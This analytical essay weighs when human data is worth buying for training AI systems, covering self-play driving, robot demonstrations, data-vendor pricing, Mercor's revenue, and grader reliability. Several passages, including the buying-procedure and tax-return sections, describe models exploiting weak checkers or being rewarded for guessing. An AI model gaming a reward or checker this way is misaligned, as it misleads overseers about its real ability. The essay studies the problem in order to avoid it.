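Adding half an hour of human driving data to a program's training in simulation cut its at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and 60 times as much data didn't reduce them further. A model that learned mainly by imitation, from 52 days of driving, had an at-fault collision rate of 1.6%. But the human data also made the first program leave the road more often, so its overall success rate barely changed. The program also used human data beyond those 30 minutes, because every simulated scene took its starting positions and destinations from recorded traffic.

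Other researchers are still trying to do without human data. *SHRED* (2026) trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together without recorded traffic, using a separate reward for each type. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends self-play to programs that drive from camera images, also without human driving paths. However, the paper predicts that the most capable real-world systems will combine self-play with human data.

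### What would better simulators replace?

For a task like inserting a plug, an accurate simulator could probably replace the demonstration, because the goal is clear and the demonstration only helps the robot get started. But for a single plug, recording one demonstration and letting the robot practise for eight minutes is likely to be quicker than modelling the plug, the socket and the friction between them. Simulation makes more sense for a robot that has to handle thousands of different plugs, hooks and drawers, because practising on each one separately would take far too long.

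Robots will probably need demonstrations for longer when handling cloth, food and other soft materials. Faster simulation alone won't help, because a policy can exploit a simulator's errors just as a language model exploits a weak checker. In early tests by Sisask and colleagues, simulated cars took sharp bends at speeds impossible on a real road until the team added a limit on tyre grip. That error is easy to notice in a car, but it would be much harder to notice that a simulated shirt folds a little too easily.

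Even a perfect physics simulator wouldn't show which car people expect to give way or where a family keeps its cups. Developers can write some of these customs and habits into the reward and have the program learn others from recordings. The driving results suggest that a small amount of human data may be enough to teach them when the program can learn the rest through practice, but nobody has yet shown this for a robot working in someone's home.

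## What human data is worth collecting now?

AI companies rarely publish what data they buy, so the best evidence comes from people in the industry, such as those Barber and Denain interviewed in early 2026. Labs bought mathematics and coding tasks first, and coding is still a major market. Much of the recent growth has been in enterprise tasks, such as updating customer records or making slides from a brief. One founder expected these to "explode this year" because labs look for work that is both valuable and easy to measure.

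Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though in rare cases an especially complex programming task can cost $20,000. The environment costs extra, from about $20,000 for a copy of a website to about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex program like Slack, the office messaging service. One copy can support hundreds of tasks, so a $300,000 copy used for 500 tasks adds only $600 to the cost of each. A lab that wants to keep its rivals from buying the same thing pays four to five times as much.

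ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* describes what AI labs get when they buy data. A lab that wants its model to make better slides might receive a working copy of PowerPoint and a rubric that consultants or designers helped write. For coding, data vendors pay companies for their private repositories, which record real bugs and how engineers fixed them.

Labs use environments mainly for reinforcement learning, but they also keep a model's successful attempts as examples for supervised fine-tuning. One founder said that labs behind the leaders tend to prefer this, because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to run and adding examples is easy. Many of these examples come from models, and a person may only have verified the solution. But labs still pay people for demonstrations. OpenAI has reportedly had former investment bankers build financial models as training examples, according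 to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an analysis of whether a shortage of data could hold AI back.

The interviewees said that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work is the main limit on growth. 周 (2026), in *揭秘Mercor*, a Chinese feature on the data company Mercor, reports that on some of its projects a writer creates each task and a reviewer approves it, discards it or sends it back. For one kind of fault-finding task, an engineer writes 500 to 1,000 lines of normal system records, mixes in 10 to 20 lines that show symptoms of a fault, and sets up chat messages, monitoring software and a reference repair. A mistake in any of these could make the task misleading or impossible.

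### What a bad task costs

Training a model on a task usually costs a lab more than buying the task. Mechanize, a company that makes training environments, estimates that training on one task uses about $2,400 of computing. The purchase price is then 8% of the $2,600 total for a $200 task, and 45% of the $4,400 total for a $2,000 task. If the model learns nothing from the $200 task, the lab has wasted up to $2,600, or 13 times the purchase price.

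With training at $2,400 per task, a lab spends $2,600 in total on a $200 task and $4,400 on a $2,000 task. If every $2,000 task is good, the $200 tasks are the better buy only if more than 59% of them are good (2,600/4,400). But a lab can avoid much of the waste by testing tasks before it trains on them. If a test costs $50 and only one cheap task in five passes, the lab pays $1,000 for five tasks, $250 to test them and $2,400 to train on the good one, for a total of $3,650, which is still less than $4,400.

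This works only if the test finds the faults. A few dozen attempts will show that a task is too hard for the model or broken. They may not reveal a grader that accepts wrong solutions, and training on such a task can make the model worse, which is a bigger loss than the wasted computing. So money is probably better spent on having experts examine a sample of attempts than on more tasks of unknown quality.

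Mechanize has an interest in a high estimate, since a high figure makes expensive tasks look like a bargain. Computing costs also vary enormously. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang describe a model for database queries trained on 600 examples with $360 of computing, or 60 cents per example. They estimate that each example would cost about $100 to produce. In a small project like this, nearly all the money goes to data, and a bad example wastes little more than its own price.

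Zhu and Kang also estimate that data labelling in 2024 cost 3.1 times as much as the computing for leading models, counting only each model's final training run. Barber and Denain expect spending on computing to far exceed spending on environments, but they count all the computing used in research and development, a projected $19 billion in 2026 for OpenAI alone. By comparison, Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year.

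### What sales figures can show

Mercor started in 2023 as a recruitment service and now hires experts to make training data and tests. Its gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models, the large general models behind products like ChatGPT. In November, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion (CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026) lists the investors). NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* reports that Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, claimed $250 million in gross sales for the latest month, a rate of $3 billion a year.

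Contractors reportedly receive 60–70% of what Mercor bills, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. At that rate, Mercor would keep $75–100 million of $250 million in monthly billings to cover all its other costs.

Mercor now sells rubrics, custom tests and environments as well as experts' answers. This year it bought Deeptune, a start-up that had copied hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise in. But these revenue figures are broken down by customer, not by kind of data, so we can't tell from them whether spending on demonstrations is rising or falling. Mercor has told potential investors to expect revenue of nearly $69 billion in 2030, with more than half coming from large companies outside AI. That would be about 23 times the current rate, and Mercor had an incentive to forecast high because it was raising money.

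Foody (2026) claims in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models improve, and that Mercor's network has more than five million experts. Far fewer are working at any one time. Mercor said in May that just over 30,000 contractors were active each week, together earning more than $14 million. That is about $470 each, or roughly four hours' work at the average of $111 an hour that Mercor advertises.

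Labs are better placed than anyone to measure whether this data works, so their repeat orders are some evidence that it does. But a lab may buy a large batch before it knows which part will help, or buy because its rivals have. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese labs have bought the same products as leading American labs because they take those purchases as a sign of quality. Demand can also fall for reasons unrelated to the data's quality, as when Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach. The sellers' revenue therefore can't replace a comparison of models trained with and without the data.

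### Will measured results replace human data?

In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton predict that AI will soon learn mostly from its own experience. They argue that the supply of human data good enough to improve a strong model is running out. They also object to training on ratings that people give an action before its result is known, because raters won't reward a good idea they don't recognise. They propose that agents instead act over long periods and learn from the measured results. For example, a fitness assistant could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from its student's exam results.

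The objection to having people rate actions before seeing the results is convincing in fields with a quick and accurate measure of success. Go experts would have rejected some of the moves that win games for today's programs. The objection is weaker when results arrive slowly. If an AI Spanish tutor had 100,000 students and each took an exam every three months, it would receive 400,000 results a year, less than a tenth of the number of attempts in R1-Zero's training. Each result would also come from a different student or a different stage of learning, so it would be hard to tell which of the tutor's choices had helped. The tutor might also learn to teach exam technique instead of Spanish.

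Silver and Sutton still see a role for people in training, because a reward can include a person's report of whether a cake tasted good or a headache got better. These reports are human-generated data, but they describe a result the person experienced, so they require no skill at baking or medicine. A developer who accepts this argument would therefore spend less on experts' opinions of a plan and more on records of what happened when people followed it.

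### Does inefficient learning require more experts?

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that recent progress has come mostly from more and better data, and that models need so much of it because they learn inefficiently. A person hears and reads about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood. A model trained on 20 trillion to 200 trillion tokens gets 100,000 to 1 million times as much.

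Bigger models learn more from the same data, but Patel calculates that size alone can't close this gap. He uses a formula from the Chinchilla study of how models improve with scale:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is its parameter count and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers fitted to experiments, with α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a given amount of computing, the loss is lowest when α × A/N^α equals β × B/D^β, so the size term (A/N^α) is 0.28/0.34 = 0.82 times the data term (B/D^β). An infinitely large model would eliminate the size term. The data term could then grow to 1.82 times its previous value without raising the loss, so D could shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5.

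An 8.5-fold reduction is tiny compared with a factor of 100,000. But the formula applies to only one way of training, so it doesn't rule out a much more efficient method. Patel himself doubts that evolution gave people a head start equivalent to pretraining, because the human genome holds only about 3 gigabytes, far less than a frontier model. If he is right, people learn in a much better way, and AI researchers might find one too.

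Patel also argues, correctly, that a model must have some chance of success before reinforcement learning can help, but the conclusion that it needs vast numbers of expert examples in every field is too strong. When Sun and colleagues taught a small model a programming language it had never seen, it learned from partial credit and a great many scored attempts, with no expert solutions. The plug-inserting robot needed one demonstration. Where a good checker exists, a model that learns inefficiently can make up for it with more attempts. Inefficient learning makes experts so expensive only where there is no checker.

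Patel's evidence that data drives progress is also ambiguous. Open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, and he thinks this is because developers can copy data through a public service but can't copy training tricks. However, the answers they copy come from a model that benefited from both its data and those tricks. Von Werra's similar argument also doesn't separate the effect of data from other causes.

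Patel is more persuasive about which data will pay for itself. If $10 million of expert data lets a model do a common office task 100 million times, the data costs ten cents per task. For a specialised job that comes up only 10,000 times, the same spending comes to $1,000 per job, and hiring a person may be cheaper. Training a model that learns very inefficiently can therefore become profitable for common work long before it does for rare work.

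### When the data has to be better than the best people

Forethought separates three things a buyer might mean by "more data". Quantity is more of what the model already has, such as another 10,000 spreadsheets. Quality is better examples of the same skill, such as spreadsheets from experts instead of students. Coverage is data that adds knowledge or skills the existing data lacks. For example, if the model has trained only on finished spreadsheets, a recording of an expert building one would add coverage.

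Most improvements in data quality so far have brought the data closer to what the best people can do. Developers filter out poor text, hire better-qualified experts and build tasks from software that skilled engineers wrote. These methods can't take the data past that level, because no one can demonstrate the next one. Forethought expects progress beyond that point to be harder but not to stop. People and models can often set a hard problem and check the answer without being able to solve it, and a model can think for longer to produce better examples than usual, then train on them.

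Forethought argues more broadly that this difficulty wouldn't prevent AI research from speeding up once AI systems do most of it. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If the lack of better human data makes each take 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so progress is slower but still accelerates. This assumes the same proportional delay each time. If the improvements instead took 1.5, 3 and 6 times as long, each would take 18 months and progress wouldn't accelerate.

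A constant delay is plausible in formal mathematics, because Lean checks a superhuman proof as reliably as a student's. But where people do the checking, the delay could grow with each advance. AI research includes both kinds of work. Forethought accepts that a shortage of data might significantly delay the initial automation of AI research, because there is plenty of code to learn from but much less data that demonstrates good research taste.

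Wider coverage would be quick to collect if models learned as efficiently as people. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, they would capture about 300 years of experience. It expects AI systems to invent a learning method that could make good use of such recordings, but nobody has that method yet. Companies might also refuse to share records of how they work, since these may give them an advantage over competitors. Forethought suggests that a model trained on a company's records could be reserved for that company's use.

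For someone buying data today, the three categories of quantity, quality and coverage are more useful than the forecast. In fields where answers can be checked reliably, models can produce much of the quantity themselves and sometimes improve the quality. They can't infer a company's unwritten procedures or this year's change in the law, so data that covers such things is the safest purchase.

### A way to choose

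A developer can start with a trial. It needs a few hundred realistic tasks that stay out of training, some experts to judge the results, and the current model's attempts at each task. The results should show which condition for learning without demonstrations is missing, and therefore what to buy:

| What the trial shows | Likely problem | What to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt fails, but an expert can solve the task | No early success | A few demonstrations, easier tasks or a way to give partial credit |
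| Attempts pass, but experts reject them | Weak checker | Audits, better tests and examples of wrong answers that passed |
| Experts agree on which result is better but can't fully say why | Unstated standard | Comparisons and examples of excellent work |
| Each attempt is slow, expensive or impossible to repeat | Costly trials | A simulator, or demonstrations and records of past results |
| Almost every attempt passes, and experts approve | None at this level | Harder tasks, or nothing |

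If experts disagree about which result is better, more of their ratings won't help until someone decides whose standard the model should follow.

The developer should then buy a small batch and train two copies of the model, one with the new data and one without. The developer could also spend the same amount on extra practice for a third copy, to test whether the data is the best use of the budget. All the copies have to train until their performance levels off, because an early lead may not last.

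The test has to be large enough to detect the gain. With 400 test tasks, one attempt at each and a pass rate near 50%, the difference between two copies has a margin of error of about seven points, so the test couldn't reliably detect a three-point improvement. With 1,600 tasks the margin falls to about 3.5 points, but at $200 each those tasks would cost $320,000. A developer with less to spend can have each copy attempt the same tasks many times and compare the results task by task. This removes some of the random variation, but it can't make up for a test that covers too few kinds of work.

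If the first batch helps, the next one should double the total. Suppose a model passes 40% of the test tasks without the data, 48% with 100 examples, 53% with 200 and 55% with 400. At $2,000 an example, the last doubling cost $400,000 and added two points. The next would cost $800,000 and probably add less. At this point the developer should repeat the diagnosis, because the problem may have changed. For example, demonstrations may have given the model its first successes, and it may now be passing tasks by exploiting a weak checker.

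Purchased data also loses value over time. ChinaTalk points out that a developer who waits long enough can have a model like GPT-6 Astra make good slides, or even build the environment for practising slide-making. Stockpiling data that the next generation of models could produce makes little sense, but an accurate record of how customers used a product this year may be impossible to recreate.

### Tax returns and speeches

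A tax return has a mostly objective answer, so a program can check the model's figures against an accountant's. The model can also retry the same return as often as necessary. Current models can probably complete some simple returns already, so a large set of worked returns would be a poor first purchase. The developer should instead buy difficult tasks, such as returns that involve messy receipts, a move abroad halfway through the year, or new tax rules. A $20,000 copy of a tax program and 500 tasks at $200 each would cost $120,000 in total.

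The trial would probably reveal a weak checker. For example, a client's bank statement might include a deposit of $5,000 marked "Mum". It could be a gift or payment for work, and a good accountant would ask. If a model guesses "gift" and is right, its return will match the reference, so training would reward it for not asking. Accountants could fix this by adding a simulated client who answers questions and by including cases where the obvious guess is wrong. They could also mark where competent accountants disagree, so that the checker accepts more than one defensible answer.

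A program can check a speech's length, names and many of its facts, but not whether it is moving or sounds like the person who will give it. The audience's reaction is real evidence of whether the speech worked, but the speaker can't give two versions to the same audience under the same conditions. The developer therefore has to work with a standard that nobody has stated and speeches that are hard to test.

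The most useful data would be the speaker's own earlier speeches, along with drafts showing what the speaker crossed out and wrote instead. Experienced speechwriters could compare pairs of new drafts for structure and rhythm, but the speaker has to judge whether a draft expresses what he or she means. Fine-tuning would cost around $80 and 100 comparisons $750 at the prices in Chakrabarty and colleagues' writing experiment. With a margin of error of about ten points either way, 100 comparisons would be enough to show whether the fine-tuned model's drafts win clearly, but too few to support long training against a reward model.

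Human demonstrations are worth more for writing a speech than for preparing a tax return, although the tax return requires more technical knowledge. An accountant's knowledge is more valuable for writing tasks and building the checker that grades the model's answers than for demonstrating how to prepare a return.

### What can people judge when the work is better than theirs?

Experts are already losing track of which problems are hard for models. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who trains models for the data company Surge, writes problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, then sees ChatGPT answer them within half an hour, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. This is only one person's experience, but it suggests that developers should judge difficulty by the model's measured pass rate and use the expert's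 time to confirm that the problem and its answer are right.

Confirming the answer gets harder too, because a better model's remaining mistakes are usually harder to see. Suppose half of a model's answers are flawed and a grader misses 20% of the flaws. Of 100 answers, the grader approves 50 good ones and 10 flawed ones, so 17% of the approved answers are flawed. Later, only 20 answers in 100 are flawed, but the grader misses 70% of these subtler flaws. It then approves 80 good answers and 14 flawed ones, so a user who relies on its approval still gets a flawed answer 15% of the time, even though the model's error rate has fallen by more than half.

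Training also becomes less effective. At first, the grader approved every good answer and 20% of flawed ones, a difference of 80 percentage points. The difference is now 30 points, so each comparison discourages mistakes much less. If the grader missed every flaw, training would not discourage them at all.

Using a model as the grader doesn't automatically solve this. 周 reports that, according to Mercor, AI grading agreed with human reviewers 89% of the time on its APEX tests. That agreement is useful for work that people judge well. But when reviewers can't judge the work reliably, a grader that matches them will also repeat their mistakes, and a better grader would disagree with them more often.

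A developer can measure how far to trust human graders by planting known errors in good work. If lawyers find nine out of ten errors planted in a contract, the developer can put a lot of trust in their approval. If they find only three, the developer needs another kind of check. Graders may do better when they examine one clause or step at a time, or when a second model points out possible errors for them to check. The test is limited, though, because a strong model may make mistakes that nobody would think to plant.

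People can judge some results without understanding how the model achieved them. A patient who couldn't choose a drug can say whether the pain has stopped, and an engineer who couldn't design a bridge can measure how far it bends under a load. People are also the authority on what they want, so a speaker can reject a brilliant speech because it makes a promise they don't want to make. These judgments reveal little about rare or delayed harm. A patient can't feel that a drug will damage the liver in ten years, and by the time enough patients discover the damage, the developer may have trained several more models on their early praise.
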